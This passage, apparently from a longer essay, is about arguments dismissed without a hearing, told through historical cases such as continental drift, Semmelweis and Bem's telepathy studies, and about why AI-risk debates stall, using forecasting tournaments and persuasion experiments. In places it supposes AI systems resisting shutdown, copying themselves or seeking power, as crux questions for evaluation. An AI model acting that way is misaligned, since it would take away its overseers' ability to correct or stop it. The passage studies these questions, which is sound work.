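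Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Similarly, people who couldn't have judged a forecast about language models in 2020 can now check whether it came true. A forecaster who was repeatedly right about what AI could do has earned some trust on what it will be able to do next, but less on whether it would seek power, since someone who predicts test scores well may still be bad at predicting motives.

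*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices are badly placed to settle an expert dispute for themselves, but it is more pessimistic about the whole approach. With the case for AI risk, though, a novice can learn something without settling the whole dispute. She can choose a step she can follow, such as the argument about shutdown, and ask an expert who rejects the case whether that step fails, and why.

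## Arguments dismissed unheard in other disputes

A quick rule that throws out most bad arguments will sometimes throw out a good one. People whose ideas are ignored often cite Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who proposed in 1912 that the continents move, or Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian obstetrician who told doctors in 1847 to disinfect their hands. They cite telepathy less often, although most psychologists ignored the experiments on it for decades. Some atheists openly decline to read theology. In all four disputes, people rejected a claim without answering the case for it, but the claims fared very differently.

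| Claim | What people said instead of answering | Who engaged | What settled it | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | It is a fairy tale and bad science | Geologists and physicists, mostly in Europe | Magnetic measurements in the 1950s and 1960s | Yes, though Wegener had the cause wrong |
| Doctors' hands spread childbed fever | Little that historians agree on | Obstetricians in several countries | Germ theory | Mostly |
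| People can sense things without the senses | It can't be true | A few critics, then many after 2011 | Large repeat experiments, for most psychologists | Almost certainly not |
| God exists | Nobody needs to study a naked emperor's clothes | Philosophers on both sides | Nothing so far | Still disputed |

### Continental drift

Wegener started from facts that geologists already knew. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar fossils and rocks appear on continents separated by an ocean. He thought some of his strongest evidence came from ancient climates. An ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago left traces over almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts. On Wegener's map of the joined continents, these traces cluster around the South Pole, which impressed even his critics, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

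Geologists also needed a new theory. Many had believed that mountains formed as the Earth cooled, shrank and wrinkled. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes three discoveries that refuted this idea: the Alps and the Appalachians contain far more folding than cooling could produce, mountains float on denser material below, and radioactivity heats the Earth from within. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes him to rebut the suggestion that Wegener's theory came too early.

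Some of the objections to Wegener were good. He suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed that surveys showed Greenland moving west more than 30 meters a year, which is hundreds of times faster than continents really move.

By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that continents drift because heat from radioactivity makes the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly and carry them along, which is close to the modern account. Many geologists read him and thought he had found the cause, but opposition among American geologists continued. Oreskes rejects the common textbook claim that geologists dismissed drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents.

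Oreskes gives three other reasons why American geologists rejected continental drift. They valued weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and they thought Wegener had picked his theory first and then looked for support. They had measured gravity across the United States very successfully with a model in which the crust floats at a uniform depth, but drifting continents would have squeezed the crust into uneven thicknesses. They also assumed that the past resembled the present, so they expected fossils found in the tropics to be of tropical species, and moving continents would undermine such inferences.

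The objection about gravity is a real argument against drift, though a mistaken one. The complaint about method could justify checking whether Wegener had left out inconvenient evidence, but it doesn't show that the continents stayed still. According to Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, American geologists called the theory "unscientific", which looks more like what Gieryn called boundary work. Historians still disagree about why American geologists rejected drift. Pellegrini (2019) mentions that some blame American chauvinism and finds Oreskes's account subtler. Many historians also think that persuasive papers at a 1926 symposium in New York turned American geologists against Wegener, but *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes both that the symposium had this effect and that its papers justified rejecting every version of drift.

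Wegener's critics were not always careful. The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) describes how Ralph Chaney, an American expert on fossil plants, dismissed Wegener's work on ancient climates as amateurish. Chaney apparently didn't know that Wegener and his father-in-law had written the leading textbook on the subject.

Bailey Willis, another American, did more damage to the case for continental drift by offering a different explanation for the fossils. In 1933 he and Charles Schuchert proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once joined the continents, allowing animals to walk across, and had later sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain, but American geologists widely accepted the idea. When the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough case for drift in 1937, it had little effect in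 North America. In 1944 Willis called drift a fairy tale and wrote that discussing it further would only clutter the literature and confuse students. His colleagues could believe that somebody had explained the fossils, and the weakness of the explanation made little difference to them.

New kinds of evidence reopened the question. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. In the 1950s British geophysicists found that the directions recorded in old rocks didn't match the present field, so either the magnetic poles or the continents had moved. Comparing India with Australia suggested that the continents had. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward.

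The idea that the sea floor spreads led to a risky prediction. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed direction many times, so if the sea floor was spreading during those reversals, the rock on either side of a ridge should have parallel stripes magnetized in alternating directions. By 1966, scientists had found these stripes in data from sea floor surveys that the American navy had funded for military reasons. Within a few years, most geologists accepted that continents move.

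None of this evidence existed in 1926, so a geologist could reasonably say then that drift was unproven. Even Chester Longwell of Yale, who stayed opposed to drift, granted that it "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas".

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s Vienna's general hospital had two maternity clinics, one where medical students trained and one where midwives did. In 1846 about 11 percent of the mothers in the students' clinic died, compared with under 3 percent in the midwives' clinic. After a colleague was cut during an autopsy and died with symptoms like the mothers', Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the students' clinic, concluded that students were carrying something from corpses to the women they examined. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the clinic's death rate fell to around 1 percent in 1848.

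In the popular version, which NDTV's *Ignaz Semmelweis* repeats, Semmelweis's colleagues then rejected both him and the practice. *Semmelweis and his thesis* (Loudon, 2005) lists the rest of the legend: he was the first to discover that childbed fever was contagious, his discovery virtually ended the disease, and his opponents drove him to madness and an early death. But Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had shown in 1795 that doctors and midwives carried the disease from patient to patient, and the American doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes argued the same in 1843. Childbed fever kept killing many women until the 1930s, when doctors got effective drugs.

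Semmelweis's contemporaries did engage with him. Gustav Michaelis, an obstetrician in Kiel, tried chlorine handwashing and saw deaths fall. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected in 1848 that a few months of figures might be chance, since deaths rose and fell anyway, and that the traces left under a fingernail seemed too small to kill anyone. These were sensible objections before anybody knew that the traces contained bacteria, which multiply. Semmelweis was slow to answer them and published no full account until his book of 1860–61, so for over a decade foreign doctors mostly relied on other people's summaries.

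He also claimed too much when he said that decaying animal matter caused every case of the disease. Many doctors blamed bad air or thought there were several causes, and they could point to women who had caught it far from any corpse.

Politics made Semmelweis's position worse. According to the New York Review of Books, he supported a legion of rebellious students during the revolution of 1848 and lectured in its uniform. This angered the hospital's old guard, including his conservative chief, Johann Klein, who rejected his arguments about cleanliness and let his post lapse in 1849.

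More recent writers have blamed Semmelweis himself, pointing to the open letters in which he called other professors murderers. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls this explanation a myth created over the last 40 years. The letters probably didn't win anyone over, but they date from 1861 and 1862, so they can't explain why people had rejected his ideas a decade earlier.

Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) reports another explanation, from Niklas Juth and his co-authors. They argue that doctors rejected Semmelweis's findings because these didn't fit the accepted way of thinking, not because the evidence was weak. That may excuse the doctors who doubted his theory, but it is a poor excuse for not trying the washing. Chlorine was cheap, and a doctor who thought the theory was nonsense could still have followed the procedure for a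 year and counted the deaths. Some hospitals evidently kept washing. In most years of the 1850s, after Semmelweis left Vienna, deaths there stayed well below their old level, although the usual account is that they returned to it.

Germ theory settled the dispute after Louis Pasteur identified the bacteria responsible in 1879. They can come from a corpse, but also from a living patient or a doctor's throat. Semmelweis was right that doctors' hands spread the disease, though his account of its source was too narrow. A museum in Budapest has since added to his legend. *Searching for Semmelweis*, by the doctor and historian Lerner, describes a display there that quotes the surgeon Joseph Lister on how much he owed to Semmelweis. Lister actually said that Semmelweis had not influenced his work.

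### Parapsychology and Daryl Bem

Parapsychologists study telepathy and other claimed ways of getting information without the senses. J. B. Rhine made the field famous in the 1930s with card-guessing experiments at Duke University. Donald Hebb, one of the leading psychologists of his time, wrote in 1951 that Rhine had offered enough evidence to convince psychologists on almost any other issue. Hebb still rejected Rhine's claims because they made no sense to him given physics and physiology, and he admitted that his rejection was literally prejudice.

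Many of his colleagues seem to have agreed. In a 1979 survey of American professors, about a third of the psychologists called extrasensory perception impossible, compared with 2 percent of the other professors. They had reasons to be suspicious. Investigators had been catching mediums cheating for a century, and promising results tended to disappear when someone else repeated the experiment. A few psychologists did examine the evidence. Ray Hyman, a skeptic, spent years going through telepathy experiments, and in 1986 he and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton published a joint list of standards for future experiments.

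Daryl Bem was harder to ignore, because he was an eminent social psychologist at Cornell and published in one of the field's best journals. His 2011 paper there reported nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. In one of them, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students guessed right 53.1 percent of the time instead of the expected 50. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

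Bem had used the ordinary methods of his field, so psychologists who believed that he must be wrong had to ask what else those methods could seem to prove. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and his colleagues argued in the same issue of the journal that Bem had mixed exploring his data with testing a hypothesis. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests where there is nothing to find, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Readers who see only the successful test will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

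That same year Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that much less searching is needed. A researcher could raise the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 61 percent by choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants when a result fell short, and making a couple of similar decisions. They used such choices to produce the false result that listening to a Beatles song made students a year and a half younger.

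Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French failed three times to reproduce one of Bem's experiments. The journal that had published Bem's work rejected their paper because it didn't publish replications. Jeff Galak and his colleagues ran seven replications with 3,289 people and found an average effect of almost zero. In the most careful attempt, published in 2023, believers and skeptics agreed on the design beforehand. Its 2,115 participants guessed the position of erotic pictures correctly 49.89 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

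By then psychologists had started checking more widely accepted findings too. In 2015 a large collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. The results were significant in 97 percent of the originals but only 36 percent of the repeats. Bem's paper had made the problem hard to deny, though a major fraud that came to light in 2011 also helped prompt the checks.

The psychologists who had dismissed parapsychology were almost certainly right about telepathy, but by not asking how its experimenters kept getting positive results, they missed a way to measure how often standard methods go wrong. If telepathy doesn't exist, every positive result in the field comes from chance, error or fraud. Allan Crossman made this point in a 2009 LessWrong post, calling parapsychology "the control group for science".

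### The Courtier's Reply

After Richard Dawkins published *The God Delusion* in 2006, the biologist H. Allen Orr wrote a scathing review of it. Another biologist, P. Z. Myers, answered Orr with a satire, which Religion Dispatches' *Can Atheists Simply Ignore Theology?* describes. Myers borrowed Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor who wears no clothes. In the satire, a courtier complains that Dawkins, who has noticed that the emperor is naked, hasn't read the learned treatises on the emperor's boots and hat. The "Courtier's Reply" is Myers's name for the complaint that atheists don't know enough theology.

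Dawkins was delighted and quoted it. The philosopher Eric Reitan observes in *The Piety That Lies Between* (2009) that Dawkins defends his lack of theological expertise almost entirely with this satire. Bethinking's *New Atheism's Wardrobe Malfunction* reports that Dawkins also says nobody has to study "leprechology" before disbelieving in leprechauns. The biologist who writes *Sandwalk* (2015) gives the reasoning behind the joke: sophisticated theology begins with the premise that God exists, which is what atheists dispute.

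Someone who doubts that God exists has good reason to skip a book on how the Trinity works, since no discovery about the Trinity will matter to them. But theologians and philosophers also write books that argue for God's existence, and those don't start by assuming it. The philosopher Victor Reppert makes a related point in *The Courtier's Reply* (Dangerous Idea, 2011). Anyone can tell by looking that the emperor is naked, whatever the color of his imaginary clothes. Whether a piece of theology is irrelevant in the same way depends on the atheist's argument.

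Dawkins's main argument is that anything able to design the universe would have to be at least as complex as the universe, and so would be even more improbable. Many theologians have held that God is not complex at all and has no parts. That doctrine may be false or even meaningless, but it contradicts one of Dawkins's premises, so he can't dismiss it as irrelevant. He answers the philosopher Richard Swinburne's version of it in The God Delusion, arguing that a being who keeps track of every particle couldn't be simple. He engaged more on this point than the satire would have required of him.

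Luke Muehlhauser, whom The Secular Frontier quotes, separates the courtier's complaint from a fair one that he calls the "Not My Theology Reply", in which a believer says that an argument refutes somebody else's God but not hers. Muehlhauser answers that the argument probably wasn't aimed at her. An atheist can therefore refute a popular idea of God without reading everything, as long as he doesn't claim to have refuted every idea of God.

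The story of the emperor's new clothes can't settle who is right, because it assumes that the emperor is naked. Dawkins's critics have used it too. *The Emperor's Incoherent New Clothes* (2010) casts Dawkins as the emperor and his admirers as the court.

Deferring to specialists doesn't settle the matter either. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about two-thirds accepted or leaned toward atheism, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned toward theism. The specialists may know the better arguments, or people who already believe in God may be more likely to choose the specialty.

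### Whether fields open up when their leaders die

In a 1961 article in *Science*, the sociologist Bernard Barber observed that scholars had written a great deal about religious and political resistance to science but very little about resistance from scientists. He collected cases and sorted them by cause. Scientists had resisted discoveries that conflicted with their theories or their ideas about method, and discoveries by people of low standing or from outside the specialty. In one case, the British Association for the Advancement of Science received a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh with his name missing. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

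Barber also discussed age. The physicist Max Planck had written that a new truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. Researchers who tested this claim found little support for it. David Hull and two colleagues reported in 1978 that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how quickly British scientists accepted evolution.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a different version of Planck's idea, about ordinary research instead of revolutions. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They divided these scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields and matched them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Because subfields tend to fade with time anyway, they compared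 the change in the number of papers after a death with the change in the matched subfields, leaving out the eminent scientists' own papers.

After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison fields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total hardly changed. The rise came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and it was concentrated among papers that later became influential:

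| How heavily later papers cited the newcomers' work | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. These are also percentages of small numbers. A subfield typically got about three papers a year from people who hadn't worked with the star, so an 8.6 percent rise means roughly one extra paper every three or four years.

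The stars don't seem to have kept newcomers out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a star, and the effect was larger where the star was more eminent. So a field can go without criticism even when its leader would have answered critics politely.

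This gives Planck some support, but it doesn't support the idea that true ideas were suppressed until the star died. The newcomers mostly brought newer ideas to the subfield's usual questions, and they didn't generally overturn what the star had believed. They also wrote no more papers in total than before, so they presumably neglected other work. Citations measure influence, and a mistaken paper can be influential too.

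### Why vindicated outsiders prove so little

Barber studied resistance to discoveries, which are by definition true claims. His cases show that scientists sometimes resist true claims, but not how often the claims they resist turn out to be true, because he left out resistance to false ones.

Popular history also leaves out most of the dismissed claims that were false. Writers prefer stories about a lonely genius who was right, and Cottier's *Continental Drift* tells Wegener's in the usual way, with a lifetime of ridicule, a death in the Arctic and then vindication. Suppose scientists dismiss 1,000 claims without a hearing, and ten of them are true. Writers later tell the stories of eight of the true claims and two of the 990 false ones. Someone who reads all ten stories will find that the outsider was right in eight, but a new claim dismissed in the same way has only a 1 percent chance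 of being true.

A dismissal would be evidence for a claim only if scientists were more likely to dismiss true claims than false ones, and hardly anyone believes that. Even the 1,000 invented claims make the comparison with Wegener look stronger than it is, because he had matching fossils and a map of ancient ice as evidence, and most neglected theorists lack such evidence.

A fairer test would start with a list of ideas dismissed at some past date, drawn up without looking at how they turned out. A few such ideas date from the 1920s. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that the rock beneath the continents melted from time to time and let them move. Daly thought that continents slid downhill over a layer of glassy rock. He urged his American colleagues to take up the question of drift, but few did. He was right that continents move, though not about how, and hardly anyone outside geology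 has heard of him.

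## Why debates stall even when both sides engage

If people disagreed about AI risk only because they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, their estimates of the risk would move closer once they did. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice with people who had strong reasons to argue well.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Institute ran a tournament on dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, who had unusually good records of predicting short-term events, and 89 were experts. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast better.

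Experts and superforecasters converged very little in a tournament on existential risks, and they disagreed most about AI, according to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023). The median AI expert finished with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with about 0.4 percent. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, which should have led them to agree on good numbers. Karger and colleagues found it most puzzling that people with an incentive to persuade each other could exchange millions of words over several months and barely change their forecasts.

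The debate may have stalled because the participants didn't engage enough. They had many dangers to discuss, and some may have spent only an hour or two on AI. The Institute's next project gave them a lot more time.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. These are the median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

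| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

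"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans mentally in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. "Severe harm" included extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being.

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but many participants said the project's arguments weren't why their estimates changed. The project also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed without it.

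The Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups simply hadn't engaged with or understood each other. Each could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. But a commenter on the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that group had put first in its own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because this point reverses the usual complaint that the argument for AI risk depends on a long chain of uncertain steps.

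Even so, these people came much closer to meeting the four-part test of engagement than most public critics do. They could also identify their disagreements, which roughly matched the premises of the argument: how long it will take AI to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. They still disagreed after identifying these points.

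Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the Institute picked them because they disagreed strongly, so people who are easily persuaded by the usual arguments were unlikely to end up in either group. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the project as an exploration of "the limits of adversarial collaboration", which seems fair. It's good evidence that more discussion wouldn't do much to change the views of people who already know the subject, but it's little evidence about people who have only read the headlines.

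### How the forecasts have fared

The Institute has since checked the tournament forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

Neither group could claim to have been more accurate, whether because of the superforecasters' skill at prediction or the experts' knowledge. Both also underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics. In July 2025, experimental systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, years before the typical participant in either group had expected. The experts had expected it sooner than the superforecasters, which is slight evidence for their judgment about the speed of progress, but not about whether a very capable system would seek power.

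### Audiences and blog readers

Most people encounter the arguments about AI risk in an audience or by reading alone. On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked a live audience to vote on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds.

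Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing to the skeptics, who won because the series scores debates by the swing. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports four points, and another account reports six. These figures deserve little weight. One attendee, commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, recalled that the final voting page wouldn't load and the organizers had to ask for votes by email afterwards, so a small swing could just reflect who replied.

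Munk Debates also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The three-point swing doesn't show that, because it counts only the difference between the people who moved each way. If the same share of each camp switched sides, a three-point swing from a 67–33 split would mean that about 9 percent of each camp switched. Roughly 6 percent of the audience would have turned against the motion, and 3 percent would have come to support it. A commenter pointed out that this puts the more popular side at a disadvantage, since its opponents have more people to win over. The skeptics could therefore have won without giving better arguments.

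Alexander ran a better-controlled test in 2016. He asked some 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, which he assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four made the case for AI risk, including one of his own. The fifth was about whether we live in a computer simulation, and served as a comparison. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he reports that readers' concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two-thirds of the effect was still there a month later. (Field's reading experiment with AI researchers was too small to detect a change of this size.)

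The four essays did about equally well, although they emphasized different steps in the argument. Perhaps readers were responding to the impression that a thoughtful person was worried rather than to particular premises. Readers could also tell that the essays were meant to persuade them, and many were fans of Alexander, so some may have reported more concern out of politeness. One commenter asked whether the results would hold up if somebody "less beloved" ran the experiment. Another noted that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. Alexander answered that the rise in concern occurred on the first day, before anyone dropped out. Dropout therefore can't explain the rise, but the people who left might have lost more of their concern afterward than the people who stayed.

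It isn't clear whether newcomers are easier to persuade. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience heard a short talk by Nate Soares, then a longer conversation in which a physicist raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, and ten experts are too few to show a pattern. In Alexander's experiment, people with little familiarity shifted by 0.8 points, which wasn't clearly different from the average.

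### Why conspiracy believers moved more

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, got much larger changes from much shorter conversations. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, answering the evidence each person gave. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

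In the first of their two main experiments, belief fell by 21 percent, compared with 1 percent in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19 percent, compared with 3 percent. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again two months later, the effect hadn't faded. The effect was still present, though weaker, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

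*Science*, which published the work, later issued *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the researchers hadn't screened participants quite as the article described and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The main finding therefore seems sound, though some of the 2024 figures may change a little.

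The contrast with the adversarial collaboration is smaller than it looks. Conspiracy believers lowered their belief by about a fifth, and the concerned participants also lowered their median estimate by a fifth, from 25 to 20 percent. The collaboration is not generally seen as a success at persuasion, partly because a gap of 20 percentage points remained. In the first conspiracy experiment, only about 27 percent of the people who argued with the model finished below the midpoint of the scale. Most of them still believed the theory, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton said in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

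Skepticism about AI risk differs from many conspiracy theories, which depend on claims that anyone can look up. Someone who thinks fire couldn't have brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel doesn't melt steel can learn that steel loses much of its strength far below its melting point. A quick search can't correct a skeptic about AI risk in the same way, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

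People can sometimes be persuaded even before the facts are settled. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes newer experiments with 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about either the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The researchers ran the experiments soon after each event, when even the investigators knew little, and the chatbot could still counter the theories. It had instructions to ask questions and to admit when nobody had enough information to draw a conclusion. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways and found that the persuasive effect survived most of the changes.

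What people already knew probably matters more. A conspiracy believer may never have talked to anyone who could answer his particular evidence. The forecasters had already spent weeks hearing answers to theirs, so another eight minutes would have added little. If this is right, a patient conversation tailored to the listener could help someone who says "just switch it off" and has never heard the usual reply, but it would help much less with someone who has heard it and finds it weak.

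Costello and colleagues also knew which way belief should move, because most of the theories were false. Belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, didn't fall, according to Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024). But a persuasive chatbot could make people more or less concerned about AI risk, and neither result would show who was right.

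### Different starting points

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they already share many beliefs and ways of judging evidence. He called disputes where people don't share these "deep disagreements". One of his examples was abortion, where two people might agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person.

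The two groups in the collaboration also relied on different precedents. If AI systems began to outperform human scientists, a skeptic would expect decades of adjustment, because the world usually changes slowly. A concerned person would expect humans to die out, as many large mammals did after humans arrived on their continents. Each can understand the other's comparison and still think it's the wrong one. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future.

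These differences are probably not deep in Fogelin's sense, because the two groups agree on what would count as evidence and can still argue from it. Both expressed their beliefs as probabilities, and the skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

One commenter suggested testing how deep the disagreement over theoretical arguments goes by asking whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they do, they have a general view about reasoning, which may or may not be correct. If they trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. The same test would work on a skeptic who rejects long arguments about AI but accepts them about economics.

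### Who has to prove what

Debates about AI risk can stall when the two sides disagree about the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if the evidence isn't good enough. A criminal court acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt, while a drug regulator refuses approval unless the company shows that the drug is safe. Suppose a laboratory tests a new AI system and finds no sign that it would resist shutdown. Someone who thinks like the court will say nobody has shown that the system is dangerous, while someone who thinks like the regulator will say nobody has shown that it is safe. They could keep arguing even if they agreed about the system and both put the risk at 5 percent.

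The right burden of proof depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as a precaution against it, the precaution is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. People can therefore agree on a precaution while disagreeing widely about the risk. Many of the skeptics in the collaboration considered their own estimates "worryingly high", although the median was only about 1 in 800.

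Whether the burden of proof for action has been met is a separate question from what to believe, but debaters often confuse the two. One commenter on the collaboration thought the skeptics had an easier job because they could "wave [their] arms" and say that nothing like this has ever happened, while the concerned group needed longer arguments to explain why the future will differ from the past.

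Another commenter agreed but said this was no excuse, because a debate about the future "is not a sporting contest" where people earn credit for defending a difficult position, and long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The case for concern had failed to sway a group of people chosen for their accurate predictions, and the commenter considered this an extremely strong sign that the case was weak. The commenter added that concerned people have more to lose by changing their minds, because they may believe they are doing the most important work in history.

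That is a good reason for concerned people to be less confident, but "extremely strong" overstates it. If superforecasters doubt multi-step arguments in general, many of them would have kept their views even if this argument were sound, so the fact that they did is weaker evidence against it. Their record is also mostly on short-term questions, and in the tournament they were no more accurate than the experts even on those.

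### Disputes about words

Some arguments continue because the two sides use a word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for this in a 2011 article on verbal disputes. Both sides try to state their disagreement without using the disputed word. Any disagreement they can still state is the real one, and if none remains, the dispute was only about the word.

This approach could help with the Munk motion. One listener might think that anything with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone "poses an existential threat", while another might reserve the phrase for something likely to happen. They could vote on opposite sides while believing the same things. During the debate, Tegmark kept asking his opponents for a probability, which is close to what Chalmers recommends. This revealed a real disagreement, since Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent and LeCun compared it to the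 chance that an asteroid will wipe us out. But a skeptical commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* called it a poor move, because constant requests for probabilities annoy people outside effective altruism and are "barely an argument". The commenter is right that a probability doesn't give anyone a reason to change their mind, though it does help show where people disagree.

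The size of the disagreement in the collaboration also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Asked about an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group gave a probability more than 150 times as high as the skeptics did. Asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave 40 percent and the skeptics gave 30 percent. A 

member of each group arguing over whether AI is "a grave danger to humanity" might therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how much they disagree. If they dropped the phrase, they would mostly disagree about when the danger will come and whether it will be fatal.

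### Waiting for events

A crux is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. Participants in the collaboration looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics would see such a finding as confirming what had been only a theory, while several more years without one would reassure concerned people.

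The Institute calculated that the answer to even this question, one of the top cruxes, would on average narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only 1.2 points. Learning the outcome of events that people often argue about, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, would narrow it less.

Probability theory explains part of this. Write C for the catastrophe and F for METR's finding. Whatever a skeptic believes, consistency requires that

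P(C) ≥ P(C | F) × P(F)

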